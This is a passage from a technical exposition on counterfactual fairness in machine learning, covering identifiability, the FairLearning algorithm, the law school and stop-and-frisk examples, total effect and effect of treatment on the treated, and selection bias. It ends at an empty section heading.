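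Presuming that a predictor is unfair because it uses a mediator is defensible when the variables are discrete, but a poor guide when they are continuous. For discrete variables, Fawkes and Evans' result from the previous section implies that an auditor who rejected every function of the features that uses a descendant of A would be wrong only in a set of models with probability zero. The red car example has continuous variables, and its predictor 3X − 6A is fair even though it uses the mediator X.

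### Plečko and Bareinboim's result

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that in a Markovian model with at least one mediator, the measures behind counterfactual fairness are not identifiable from observational data, even if the analyst knows the entire causal graph.

In their example, an employee's performance is W = −A + U_W and their salary is Ŷ = A + W + U_Y, where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and U_W and U_Y are independent and normally distributed around zero. Men perform one point worse on average, and the executive who sets salaries adds one point for being male, so each person's salary would have been the same in the other group. If U_W instead counts negatively for men, so that their performance is W = −A − U_W, the data stay the same because the normal distribution is symmetric. But the counterfactuals change, as in the coin example. A woman who performs one point above the average for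 women would, as a man, have performed one point below the average for men, and her salary would have been two points lower.

The proposition does not contradict Wu, Zhang and Wu's condition or the lemma, which certifies some predictors from the graph alone, though it seems to. One reason is that the proposition assumes a mediator. If the evidence is the full record, it includes that mediator, and Wu, Zhang and Wu also say that the quantity is not identifiable. For graphs without mediators, a theorem in Plečko and Bareinboim's own paper also shows that an effect conditional on features that A does not influence can be identified.

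The other reason is that the proposition covers two quantities. The conditional quantity compares the distribution of predictions in the two worlds among everyone who shares a record. The unit-level quantity compares the two predictions for each setting of the latent variables, and it is harder to identify, even without mediators. For example, a firm whose only interviewer ignores sex and tosses a coin hires half of each sex, as does the firm with the two one-sided interviewers. The graph A → Ŷ fits both firms, and the conditional effect of sex is identifiable and equals zero at both. But a change of sex would flip every decision at the firm with two interviewers and none at the other, so the unit-level effects are not identifiable from the data and the graph.

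For a Markovian model in which the evidence is the full record, the results fit together as follows.

| How A can influence the prediction | Conditional quantity | Unit-level quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | identifiable, no effect | identifiable, no effect |
| Only directly | identifiable | not identifiable in general |
| Through at least one mediator | not identifiable | not identifiable |

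The middle row has an exception for software that computes its score from the record by a fixed rule. No unobserved randomness affects the score, so running the program with A changed also answers the unit-level question. Plečko and Bareinboim think the notation in the 2017 paper leaves unclear which quantity the definition means. Silva's explanation of the notation supports the conditional reading, under which a graph with only a direct arrow presents no difficulty.

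Plečko and Bareinboim also object to the remedy Kusner and colleagues ask for, which is to specify the full model. They say this takes assumptions "orders of magnitude stronger" than drawing a graph, because one would have to read decision-makers' minds or have access to a company's internal systems. That is a fair description of auditing a human decision, but the designer of a predictor already knows the decision rule. She lacks the equations for the mediators, which no company has on file and which describe how sex or race affected people's schooling, jobs and neighbourhoods.

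### Whether to ask an untestable question

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that evidence cannot determine the choice between models like these. In his example, researchers give patients random doses of a drug and measure their health. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5. The average score is about 7.8 at that dose and about 9.7 at a dose of 6. If Alice's deviation from the average stays the same, she would have scored about 6.9 at the higher dose. If it changes sign, she would have scored about 12.6. Both assumptions fit the trial data equally well. De Lara points out that equations of the common form "average plus personal deviation" always give the first kind of answer, in which people keep their rank. An analyst who writes such an equation for convenience therefore assumes that Alice would have scored about 6.9.

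In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and advised researchers to study only the effects of interventions. Shpitser and Pearl reply that researchers can tell testable counterfactuals from untestable ones only by analysing them, and that an extra assumption can make an untestable one testable. In a linear model, for instance, every counterfactual is identifiable. This is correct, but the extra assumption still has to be justified. In the salary example, men's average performance is one point lower than women's under both equations, so the data are consistent with the linear equation but give no reason to prefer it to the other.

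Kusner and colleagues accept that their criterion rests on untestable assumptions, but argue that analysts should state them openly and that society should not be satisfied with guarantees that avoid counterfactuals. Loftus and colleagues add that non-trivial claims about fairness to individuals, as opposed to group averages, require a model that links the two worlds. This can matter in practice, since in French law, as De Lara notes, only the individual level has a legal basis.

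Under Dawid's approach, the two models in the school example count as equally fair, even though in one of them every applicant's job depends on their sex. The approach of Kusner and colleagues requires choosing an equation for W and defending it with knowledge of the schools.

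## Supplying the full model: latent variables and the law school example

Kusner and colleagues turned this approach into an algorithm, FairLearning, which takes training records and a causal model that includes the latent variables U. It produces a predictor that uses only U and features that are not descendants of A. By their lemma, such a predictor is counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct, which the algorithm does not check.

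### The FairLearning algorithm

The original pseudocode starts from a finished model. In practice an analyst usually knows at most the form of the equations and must estimate their coefficients, so Makhlouf and colleagues add a fitting step when they restate the algorithm. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Fit the model. Estimate the unknown coefficients of the structural equations from the training records.
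2. Sample the latent variables. For each person, draw m values of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution of U among people with that record. If no formula gives this distribution, approximate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of drawing samples by simulation. Replace each record with m copies, one for each value drawn.
3. Train the predictor. Choose the function of U and the non-descendants of A that comes closest to Y across all the copies.
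4. Predict. For a new person, average that function over P(U | x, a) and report the average.

The person's group helps to infer U in steps 2 and 4, but it is not an input to the function trained in step 3. Y is the target in step 3, but the algorithm does not use it to infer anyone's U.

The averaging in step 4 can bring back some of the unfairness that step 3 removed. In the hiring model, U_X is an applicant's leaning towards one kind of work. Sex does not affect U_X, so a score equal to it would be fair, but the firm cannot observe it and can only report its average given the record. A woman in the clerical division has a U_X between 0.5 and 1, so her score is 0.75. If she had been a man, she would have had a 40% chance of choosing the technical division and scoring 0.35, the average for men there. Otherwise she would have chosen the clerical division and scored 0.85, the average for men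 in that division. Her score would have changed in either case, even though her U_X would have stayed the same. This problem does not arise when the record determines U exactly, as in the red car example, because there is nothing to average.

### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to supply the model, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

At level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. As the lemma implies, this requires no equations or latent variables, but when A is race or sex, there may be no such features.

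At level 2, the analyst uses knowledge of the subject to postulate latent variables that influence the features without fully determining them. The predictor then uses the information in a record about these variables through P(U | x, a).

Level 3 makes every feature a deterministic function of its causes, usually through an additive error model, V = f(causes of V) + e, in which f is a function of the observed causes and e is everything else. Subtracting f from V gives the exact e for each person, which the predictor uses as an input. Kusner and colleagues expect this level to extract the most information, since it keeps whatever part of a feature the observed causes do not explain. The analyst must also assume that each person's e would have been the same had they belonged to the other group.

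### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues' main example uses a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. It includes each student's entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and first-year average grade (FYA). A school wants to predict FYA without bias by race or sex. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect all three scores, so they had no features to use at level 1.

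At level 2 they postulated a single latent variable K, the student's knowledge. With R for race and S for sex, the model is:

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The lower-case letters and σ are coefficients fitted to the data, and the Poisson distribution is a standard distribution for whole numbers. The most morally important assumption is the line for K, which gives knowledge the same distribution in every group. As a result, every average difference in scores between groups comes from the race and sex terms in the model.

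At level 3, "Counterfactual Fairness" drops the latent variable K. It predicts GPA from race and sex, then subtracts the prediction from each student's actual GPA to get a residual. It does the same for the LSAT. The paper assumes that both residuals are independent of race and sex, though they may be correlated with each other.

They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction error.

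| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| All features | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Additive errors (level 3) | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Latent knowledge (level 2) | K | 0.929 |

Kusner and colleagues attribute the residual model's lower error in the last two rows to its stronger assumption. Another likely reason is that K combines two scores into one number, while the residuals keep them separate. The errors are hard to interpret on their own because the paper does not report the error of a constant guess. Lower error is also not clearly better, since Kusner and colleagues consider the first-year grades themselves biased. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) nonetheless treats the lost accuracy as a defect of the knowledge model. It adds learned variables that stand in for U, with a setting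 that trades fairness against accuracy.

To test whether the two ordinary predictors were fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the level 2 model was true and fitted it to the data. They generated students from it, once with their actual race and sex and once with race or sex changed, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. For the predictor that used all features, the distributions differed for every change of race but hardly at all for a change of sex. The predictor that left out race and sex showed a similar pattern with smaller gaps. Sex mattered little because its fitted weights were almost the same for men and women (0.93 and 1.06 in the GPA equation, and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation).

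Kusner and colleagues reject as unwarranted the criticism that predictors built on this model were bound to look fair when judged by it. They say machine learning researchers typically assess causal methods in simulations where the true model is of the kind the method assumes, because the aim is to see how the method performs on a limited sample. They treat checking the model as a separate task with its own literature. This is a reasonable defence of an algorithm, but a law school that wanted to rank applicants by K would also need to know whether race affects scores as the equations describe, and the experiment provides no evidence about that.

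### Equal fit, different counterfactuals

"Counterfactual Fairness" acknowledges that better data would not settle the matter, because counterfactual assumptions such as structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all ...". A model may have testable implications, and it should pass those tests. The paper treats the rest as conjecture, to be revised if, for example, somebody measures a previously hidden variable.

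A small example shows how much the conjecture can matter. Suppose the records contain only A and X, and U has a standard normal distribution in both groups. Two possible equations are:

- Additive: X = 2A + U
- Mirror: X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U

For A = 0, both equations reduce to X = U. For A = 1, the additive equation gives X = 2 + U and the mirror equation gives X = 2 − U. As in the salary example, neither records nor experiments on A can distinguish them. But for a person with A = 1 and X = 3, they give different counterfactuals. The additive equation implies U = 1, so X would have been 1 in the other group, while the mirror equation implies U = −1, so X would have been −1.

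Both equations let the analyst calculate U exactly, so being able to do this isn't evidence that a model is right. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) makes this point with a similar pair of equations, Y = U and Y = sgn(X)U, where sgn(X) is 1 when X is positive and −1 when X is negative.

The choice of equation also changes what FairLearning produces from the same records. Suppose half the population has A = 1 and the outcome to be predicted is X itself. With the additive equation, the best predictor based on U is 1 + U, which gives the person above a score of 2. With the mirror equation, a high U goes with a high X in one group and a low X in the other. The two effects cancel, so the best predictor is 1 for everybody, which is useless for distinguishing between people.

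Recording another effect of U can help if A does not influence that effect. In the red car example, the accident rate is 3U regardless of the driver's race. The mirror equation implies that drivers with A = 1 and redder cars would have fewer accidents, but the insurer's records would show that they have more. The law school model cannot be checked this way because race may influence all three scores. A model with the sign of K reversed for one racial group in all three equations would fit the data equally well.

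An admissions officer would rightly reject a model in which knowledge lowers some students' grades, but "knowledge" is only the analyst's name for K, and less extreme alternatives are harder to dismiss. A person's X in the two worlds might be imperfectly correlated, for instance if some of the luck that produced it occurred in only one world. With a correlation of ρ, the person with X = 3 would have had an average X of ρ in the other world, which can be anything from −1 to 1. De Lara proposes that analysts explicitly choose this individual-level dependence instead of estimating it, and specify it separately from the part of the model that they fit to data.

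### A latent variable named "criminality"

In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues apply the same kind of model to New York's stop-and-frisk records, which police officers fill in when they stop someone. The data cover 38,609 stops of men in 2014. In the model, a single latent variable called *Criminality* influences whether the officer frisked, searched, used force on or arrested the man, and whether he was carrying a weapon. Race also influences these records, but criminality is independent of race.

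Officers made 5,659 arrests in these stops. According to the fitted model, they would have made 3,722 if every man had been White and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. Kusner and colleagues "do not claim that this model has a solid theoretical basis" and offer it as an illustration. However, their poster presents maps of these counterfactual arrests as results alongside the law school study.

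Two problems make the figures hard to rely on. The supplement describes criminality as an index of whatever else about the man the police have used, which describes police behaviour rather than crime. This latent variable can also include influences that the model omits, such as the precinct or the officer's temper. The independence assumption is also doubtful because the data contain only people whom the police chose to stop. If officers stop Black men on weaker grounds than White men, the White men in the data will on average have given stronger grounds, so the latent variable will not be independent of race.

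The published numbers also do not fit together well. Nothing influences race in this model, so the arrest rate if everyone had been White should equal the recorded rate for White men, which was 12.1%. But the 3,722 arrests predicted for that case are only 9.6% of the stops. The 6,439 arrests predicted if everyone had been Black Hispanic are 16.7% of the stops, while the recorded rate for Black Hispanic men was 19.8%. The fitted model seems to underpredict arrests for both groups.

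Makhlouf and colleagues later repeated the law school analysis and extended it to a data set on violent crime in 1,994 American communities. Each analysis used one latent variable, which they interpreted as the student's knowledge in the law school data and as "the criminality of the individual" in the crime data. The largest gap in both was between White and Black. They conclude that the law school plots corroborate the 2017 findings, but since they used the same data and a similar assumed graph, the agreement mainly confirms the calculation. Each row of the crime data describes a community, with figures such as its median income and divorce rate, so there is no individual whose criminality the analyst could infer.

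In all these models, the latent variable's name does not affect the calculation. An analyst could rename criminality "police attention" and get the same numbers. A predictor based on it would still be counterfactually fair by the lemma, but people would probably disagree much more about whether a court should use it.

### Learning what the equations would have supplied

More recent methods estimate latent variables or counterfactual features without requiring the analyst to write every equation by hand. The additive and mirror equations fit the same data, so each method still needs some other assumption to choose between them. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) makes the general point, in a discussion of image models, that abduction returns whatever latent states are defined in a model, so these states are properties of the model and not of the images.

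One popular substitute is to assume that people keep their rank. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption for decisions that software makes repeatedly about the same person. Its motivating case is a 12-week programme to reduce misuse of opioid painkillers, in which software decided each week whether a patient got a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. Such software might give fewer counsellor calls to groups whose members tend to report less pain.

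Zhang and colleagues assume that each variable has a single numerical noise term and always rises with it in both groups. They then find a person's percentile among comparable people in their own group and take the value at the same percentile in the other group. Someone with A = 1 and X = 3 is at about the 84th percentile of their group, and the 84th percentile of the other group is 1, as under the additive equation. The assumption is weaker than additivity because it also allows equations such as X = 2A + (1 + A)U, where the noise has a larger effect in one group. But it excludes the mirror equation, in which X falls as U rises for people with A = 1. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) applies similar mappings to one feature at a time, in the order given by a known causal graph. The assumption about ranks determines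 which person in one group corresponds to which in the other. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* requires such a pairing, and data alone cannot supply it.

Tan and colleagues want to allow reversals, because in robotics the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot touches it. Instead of "always rising", they require that the noise can be recovered once a variable's observed causes are fixed. They also require that any two models that fit the data differ only by a relabelling of the noise, and that the relabelling is the same in every context. They prove that all such models agree on every counterfactual. The proof relies mainly on the relabelling condition, which is close to a restatement of what the analyst wants to know. The condition fails for their own pair of equations, where the relabelling depends on the sign of X.

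*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) substitutes a known function that gives the latent variable exactly from a person's features and group. In its running example, a student's ability can be calculated from coursework and gender. Other influences on the coursework, such as a distracting neighbour, are drawn again at random in the imagined world. The method ranks each student among students of the same gender and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank across genders. The paper proves a bound on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of records, so eight times as many records roughly halve it. This guarantee covers errors from limited data but not errors in the function. The law school model has no such function, because a GPA and an LSAT score leave K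 uncertain.

*CAFE* (2026) predicts counterfactuals without a known causal graph, but it still assumes additive noise, independent errors and no hidden variables. For any one graph, it puts all its probability on a single counterfactual value. A spread in its predictions therefore reflects uncertainty about the graph, not about whether the noise acts in the same direction in both groups.

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) replace the equations with a prior, a distribution over possible causal models. They generated about 1.5 million synthetic models, each with a binary protected attribute that has no causes within the model. From each model they drew a biased data set, then cut the arrows leaving the protected attribute and recomputed the outcomes. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these fair outcomes from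 the biased data. A user with new data only has to specify which column is the protected attribute.

On 40% of 600 synthetic data sets, no competing method beat FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy. On the law school data, changing a student's race moved FairPFN's predictions by less than 0.05, although the counterfactual students again came from an assumed causal graph. When the protected attribute shared causes with other variables, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier and gave no protection. The mirror equation is a subtler problem, because no data set can distinguish two equations that fit equally well. FairPFN's output must therefore depend on how often each kind occurred in training. At every step of their synthetic models, Robertson and colleagues add the noise and then apply a function that never decreases, so reversals are probably rare.

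Pre-training on causal models is not enough by itself to ensure fairness. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu and Khalil, 2026) tested TabPFN, a related model whose training also uses synthetic causal models but has no fairness target. TabPFN predicted more accurately than the alternatives, but its fairness gains were moderate and inconsistent.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses a language model to write the counterfactual record. The researchers gave a small version of Llama 3 a person's data and asked what the record would have looked like if the person's race had been different. For a data set on urinary infections in young children, the questions included whether a child's temperature or history of infection would have changed. They then used the pairs of original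 and counterfactual records to adjust the internal activations of a trained predictor, which reduced the effect of race on its predictions.

Their method requires no causal model from the user, but it relies on what the language model has learned about the subject, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the causal model implicit in its output. The prompt asked for minimal changes and no stereotypical effects. Both instructions favour records close to the original, which could make a predictor look fairer than it is. As a check, they used an algorithm to learn a causal structure from each data set, and discarded the generated records that violated it. These were about 32% of the records in the infection data and 23% in a data set on reoffending. The algorithm assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes, so a violation may come from an error in either the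 generated record or the learned structure.

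## Total effect and effect of treatment on the treated

An analyst who cannot defend a particular set of equations can still ask how much the protected attribute changes predictions on average. Answering this question does not require working out which features a given person would have had in the other group.

The total effect (TE) compares a world in which everybody has A = a with a world in which everybody has A = a':

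TE = P(y_a) − P(y_a').

The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) makes the same comparison, but only among the people who actually have A = a:

ETT = P(y_a | a) − P(y_a' | a).

By the consistency rule, P(y_a | a) equals P(y | a), the rate observed in the records, so only the second term of ETT is counterfactual.

The term "effect of treatment on the treated" comes from the evaluation of medicines and social programmes. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, describe a policymaker who is considering closing a job-training programme and wants to know how much less its graduates would have earned without it. Comparing graduates with people outside the programme is unreliable, because those who enrol differ in their needs and qualities. In fairness research, the "treatment" is membership of a group, and authors differ over which group counts as treated. Zhang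 and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, start with the advantaged group and ask what would have happened to its members if they had belonged to the disadvantaged group, while the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues starts with the disadvantaged group.

Wu and colleagues classify this family of criteria by how much evidence each uses. TE uses none, ETT uses only the person's group, and counterfactual fairness uses the group and every feature. Li and colleagues accordingly call counterfactual fairness a "fine-grained variant of ETT conditioned on all features". Plečko and Bareinboim describe the same scale as drawing people from smaller and smaller parts of the population, until only one individual is left.

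TE and ETT are also quantities, whereas counterfactual fairness is a condition that a predictor either meets or fails. To judge whether a predictor is fair using TE, an auditor has to require that TE equal zero or, as Wu and colleagues allow for the whole family of measures, stay below a chosen threshold.

### Teachers and their classes

Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate these effects with a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to dismiss at the end of the school year. They report that a real evaluation system in Washington, D.C., called IMPACT, was unfair to teachers from minority groups. In the hypothetical system, A is the level of a teacher's class at the start of the year, low or high. A teacher should not lose her job because the school gave her weak pupils, just as she should not lose it because of her race, although class level is not a personal characteristic.

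Half of the classes are in high-income areas and half are in low-income areas. Location influences both the level of the class and the decision to dismiss, so it is a confounder.

| Location | Share of classes that are high-level | Dismissals, low-level class | Dismissals, high-level class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| High-income | 80% | 25% | 6.75% |

Of the low-level classes, 80% are in low-income areas, so the system dismisses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8% of their teachers. For high-level classes the figure is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75%, which is also 5.8%. Demographic parity holds exactly. (The formula in the survey weights these rates by P(a | c) when it should use P(c | a). The two happen to agree here because both the locations and the class levels split evenly.)

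If every class had been low-level, each location would count for half, and the system would dismiss 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13% of teachers. If every class had been high-level, it would dismiss about 4.4%. The total effect of a low-level class is therefore 8.6 percentage points. The observed gap is nevertheless 0 because teachers of high-level classes mostly work in high-income areas, where the system dismisses more people. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) subtracts the total effect from the observed gap and calls the remainder the spurious effect. Here the spurious effect is 0 − 8.6 = −8.6 points, which fully offsets the total effect.

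ETT differs between the two groups of teachers. If teachers with high-level classes had been given low-level ones, the system would have dismissed 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 25% = 20.2% of them instead of 5.8%, an increase of 14.4 points. If teachers with low-level classes had been given high-level ones, their dismissal rate would have fallen from 5.8% to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6.75% = 2.95%, a decrease of 2.85 points. Low-level classes make dismissal more likely for both groups, but the effect is about five times as large for teachers with high-level classes.

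TE is the average of these two effects, weighted by the size of each group: 0.5 × 14.4 + 0.5 × 2.85 = 8.6. This holds generally, as long as the analyst measures both effects in the same direction. A district that wants to know how much class level matters to its system would look at TE. A union that sues on behalf of the teachers with low-level classes would have to use the effect on those teachers, which is 2.85 points, about a third of TE.

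Counterfactual fairness would also condition on the location. The class does not influence where the school is, so the record contains no mediator and the w-graph problem does not arise. The comparison can be read directly from the table. A low-level class raises the chance of dismissal by 18.25 points in high-income areas and lowers it by 1 point in low-income areas. The system therefore fails counterfactual fairness in both areas, and TE averages the two opposite effects.

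### The adjustment formulas

The calculations for all teachers and for one group use the same four dismissal rates with different weights. For a confounder C, the formula behind TE is

P(y_a) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c),

and the formula for the counterfactual term of ETT is

P(y_a' | a) = Σ_c P(y | a', c) P(c | a).

Both follow in three steps. To obtain the second:

1. Split the group by the value of C. This gives P(y_a' | a) = Σ_c P(y_a' | a, c) P(c | a), which is true of any probability.
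2. Replace P(y_a' | a, c) with P(y_a' | a', c). This assumes that among people with the same c, those in group a would have responded to a' as the members of group a' do.
3. Replace P(y_a' | a', c) with P(y | a', c), by the consistency rule.

The derivation for TE is the same except that step 1 weights by P(c), the distribution of C in the whole population.

Only step 2 depends on the causal graph. By Pearl's back-door criterion, this step is valid when C contains no descendant of A and blocks every path between A and the prediction that begins with an arrow into A. Shpitser and Pearl prove that the formula for ETT is correct whenever C meets this criterion. If there are no confounders, the sums disappear, and both TE and ETT equal the gap between the groups in the records.

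These formulas contain no mediators. The difficult term in calculating counterfactual fairness was the probability that a feature would have taken one value given that it actually took another, and averaging over everybody in a group removes it. TE and ETT are therefore zero under both models in the example of the schools that teach physics or languages, but averaging can also make opposite effects cancel out.

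An analyst therefore needs to know which features are confounders and which are mediators, but not how the mediators influence one another. *PopResume* (2026), a study of résumé screeners built on language models, sorts the features into these two groups and does not specify the rest of the causal graph.

Sorting them wrongly changes the result. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example in which 12 women and 12 men apply for jobs and 5 of each are hired. The firm hires 2 of 8 women and 1 of 4 men for jobs with flexible hours, and 3 of 4 women and 4 of 8 men for jobs with fixed hours. They treat the type of job as a covariate to adjust for. Each type accounts for half of the applications, so the formula gives a hiring rate of 50% for women and 37.5% for men, a total effect of 12.5 points in women's favour.

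But they explain the pattern by saying that women apply for flexible jobs "for family reasons". If being a woman makes those reasons more likely, the type of job is a mediator, and the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. Since nothing else in the example influences both sex and hiring, the total effect is then the hiring gap in the records, which is zero. The 12.5 points would instead measure the effect of sex with the type of job held fixed. The table of applications is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to decide whether to adjust for the type of job from what they know about why people apply.

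### Two groups, and more than two

ETT is formally a counterfactual, so no experiment on A measures it directly. When A has only two values, however, it follows from an experiment and some arithmetic. Everybody belongs to one group or the other, so

P(y_a') = P(y_a' | a) P(a) + P(y | a') P(a').

The only unknown on the right is P(y_a' | a), and solving for it gives

P(y_a' | a) = [P(y_a') − P(y | a') P(a')] / P(a).

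For the teachers of high-level classes, this is (13% − 0.5 × 5.8%) / 0.5 = 20.2%, the same figure as before.

This identity, which Shpitser and Pearl note, does not use the confounder. Suppose nobody had recorded where the schools were, but the district assigned classes to teachers by lottery for a year. The lottery would break the link between location and class level, so the district could measure the 13% and the 4.4%. It could then combine these figures with the records from an ordinary year to calculate the effect on each group of teachers, provided the teachers and the system had not changed between the two years. Nobody can assign race or sex by lottery. An experiment can vary the sex a recruiter perceives, but the identity then gives only the effect of perceived sex.

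With three groups, the identity is no longer enough to find each group's rate. Suppose there are also middle-level classes, and each level accounts for a third of all classes. A lottery would show how many teachers the system would dismiss if they all had low-level classes. After subtracting the dismissals among teachers who already have such classes, the district would know the average rate for the other two groups. An average of 15% might mean 15% for both, or 5% for one and 25% for the other. This matters for race, which data sets usually record in more than two categories.

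If C meets the back-door criterion, the adjustment formula still gives the effect of treatment on the treated for each pair of groups. In other graphs, the effect on particular groups may not be identifiable even when TE is. Shpitser and Pearl give an example in which hidden causes connect A to a third variable and that variable to the outcome. P(y_a) is identifiable in this graph, but P(y_a | a') is not. Their proof has to use models in which A has more than two values, because with only two, P(y_a | a') could be calculated from P(y_a) and the observed data. They also give a graph in which even the results of every possible experiment would not identify the effect on particular groups.

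Makhlouf and colleagues put TE on the second level of Pearl's ladder, and ETT and counterfactual fairness on the third. The published version of their survey, *When causality meets fairness* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2024), presents this ranking as a guide to how difficult each criterion is to apply. The ranking is only a rough guide here, because TE and ETT are always identifiable in a Markovian model, while counterfactual fairness usually is not.

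### Hidden confounders

The simplest graph in which TE is not identifiable has an arrow from A to the prediction and a hidden cause that influences both. Researchers call it the bow graph because the two-headed arrow for the hidden cause curves over the straight one.

In the teacher example, the records cannot determine TE if they omit the school's location. An analyst would see that half of the classes are high-level and that the system dismisses 5.8% of teachers in each group. The system described above produces exactly these records, but so would a system that ignores both class and location and dismisses 5.8% of all teachers at random. TE is 8.6 points under the first system and zero under the second. Makhlouf and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their paper on identifiability, but their records match only after rounding, and TE is zero in both models. Their pair illustrates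 that P(y_a) can vary between models that look alike, but not that TE can.

A mediator can sometimes make the calculation possible. Suppose ethnic group affects job offers only through a language test, W. An applicant's unrecorded home region influences both their likely ethnic group and how readily the local office hires. Half of the applicants belong to a minority.

| Group | Pass the test | Offers among those who pass | Offers among those who fail |
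|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Minority | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Minority applicants get offers at a rate of 60% and majority applicants at 52%, which looks like an advantage for the minority. The front-door formula divides the effect of A into two links that the analyst can measure separately:

P(y_a) = Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_a* P(y | w, a*) P(a*).

The inner sum runs over both groups and measures the test's effect on offers with the mix of groups, and therefore of regions, held fixed. The survey prints the formula without this inner sum. In this example, the inner sum gives an offer rate of 70% for people who pass and 30% for people who fail. The outer sum then applies each group's pass rate. If everybody belonged to the minority, 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% would get offers, and if everybody belonged to the majority, 62% would. Belonging to the minority therefore lowers the offer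 rate by 12 points, although the raw rates suggest a gain of 8.

For ETT the formula is simpler. Shpitser and Pearl derive

P(y_a' | a) = Σ_w P(y | w, a) P(w | a'),

which keeps a group's own offer rates and changes only its pass rate. With the majority's pass rate, minority applicants would have got offers at a rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, compared with 60% in fact.

The front-door formula requires that A affect the prediction only through W, that no hidden cause influence both A and W, and that none influence both W and the prediction. An auditor who suspects that recruiters look at ethnicity itself cannot assume that the whole effect goes through the test. The other two conditions are about as doubtful, since the region where someone grew up could easily affect their test result too.

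Shpitser and Pearl also give an exact rule for when records and a graph determine ETT, and it covers attributes with any number of values. The rule uses only the part of the graph that contains the outcome and the variables that influence it, directly or indirectly. ETT is identifiable if and only if no chain of two-headed arrows in that part leads from A to a variable that A influences directly. ETT is not identifiable in the bow graph because such a chain leads from A to the prediction, which A influences directly. The language-test graph has the same chain, but ETT is identifiable there because A influences the prediction only indirectly.

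### Who gets into the data

A data set about applicants, borrowers or defendants leaves out everyone who never applied, never borrowed or was never charged. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (2022) that this omission undermines most causal fairness methods, including those that only compare groups.

Most published models assume that nothing in the model influences A and that the latent variables are independent. It follows that if the members of one group had belonged to the other, their features would on average have matched that group's. Statisticians call this ignorability, and random assignment guarantees it in a medical trial. In the law school data, it means that if the men who applied had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied, and their grades would have matched those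 of the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe if society discourages women from a career in law. Hardly anyone would believe it of the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education.

Ignorability can hold in a whole population and still fail among applicants. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are able, and every able person applies to a college. Half of the less able men also apply, but none of the less able women do. The college ignores sex and uses an unrecorded interview to admit all the able applicants and no others. It therefore admits every woman who applies and two thirds of the men. An analyst who assumes ignorability because nothing causes a person's sex would read the 33-point gap as a total effect, although the college would have made the same decision about every applicant had their sex been different.

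Fawkes and colleagues describe three situations in which the assumption still holds. The data may cover the whole population, as a census does. Who enters the data may not depend on people's features or group, as in a random sample. Or the influences on who enters may happen to balance exactly, which Fawkes and colleagues think would be hard to argue for in practice.

They also derive a test that can prove the assumption false. The Adult data set, a standard benchmark for predicting income, comes from census records, and women are only 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. If ignorability held within the data, a woman with any given record would have 0.475 times the chance of inclusion that she would have had as a man, so her chance could not exceed 0.475. But the compilers included everyone in the census who met fixed rules, such as positive working hours and yearly earnings of more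 than 100 dollars, so the chance of inclusion for women who meet the rules is 1. No model of the usual kind can therefore give the correct counterfactuals for sex in these data. Passing the test, however, is not evidence that the assumption holds.

When the assumption fails, ETT is no longer identifiable without more data or further assumptions. Fawkes and colleagues stress that the analyst then loses even group-level counterfactuals, which the usual models supplied without extra modelling. Counterfactual fairness already required added equations to link each person's features in the two worlds, and it now also requires a model of who entered the data.

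They leave race out of this analysis because they do not think ignorability is a reasonable assumption for race, even in the whole population. A child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, income and neighbourhood. Someone who thinks of race as a trait fixed at birth would treat these as confounders and adjust for them, but many social scientists think unequal resources are part of what race is and would not want to adjust them away. The two approaches would give different total effects from the same records, even if neither involved a statistical mistake.

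### Groups that do not overlap

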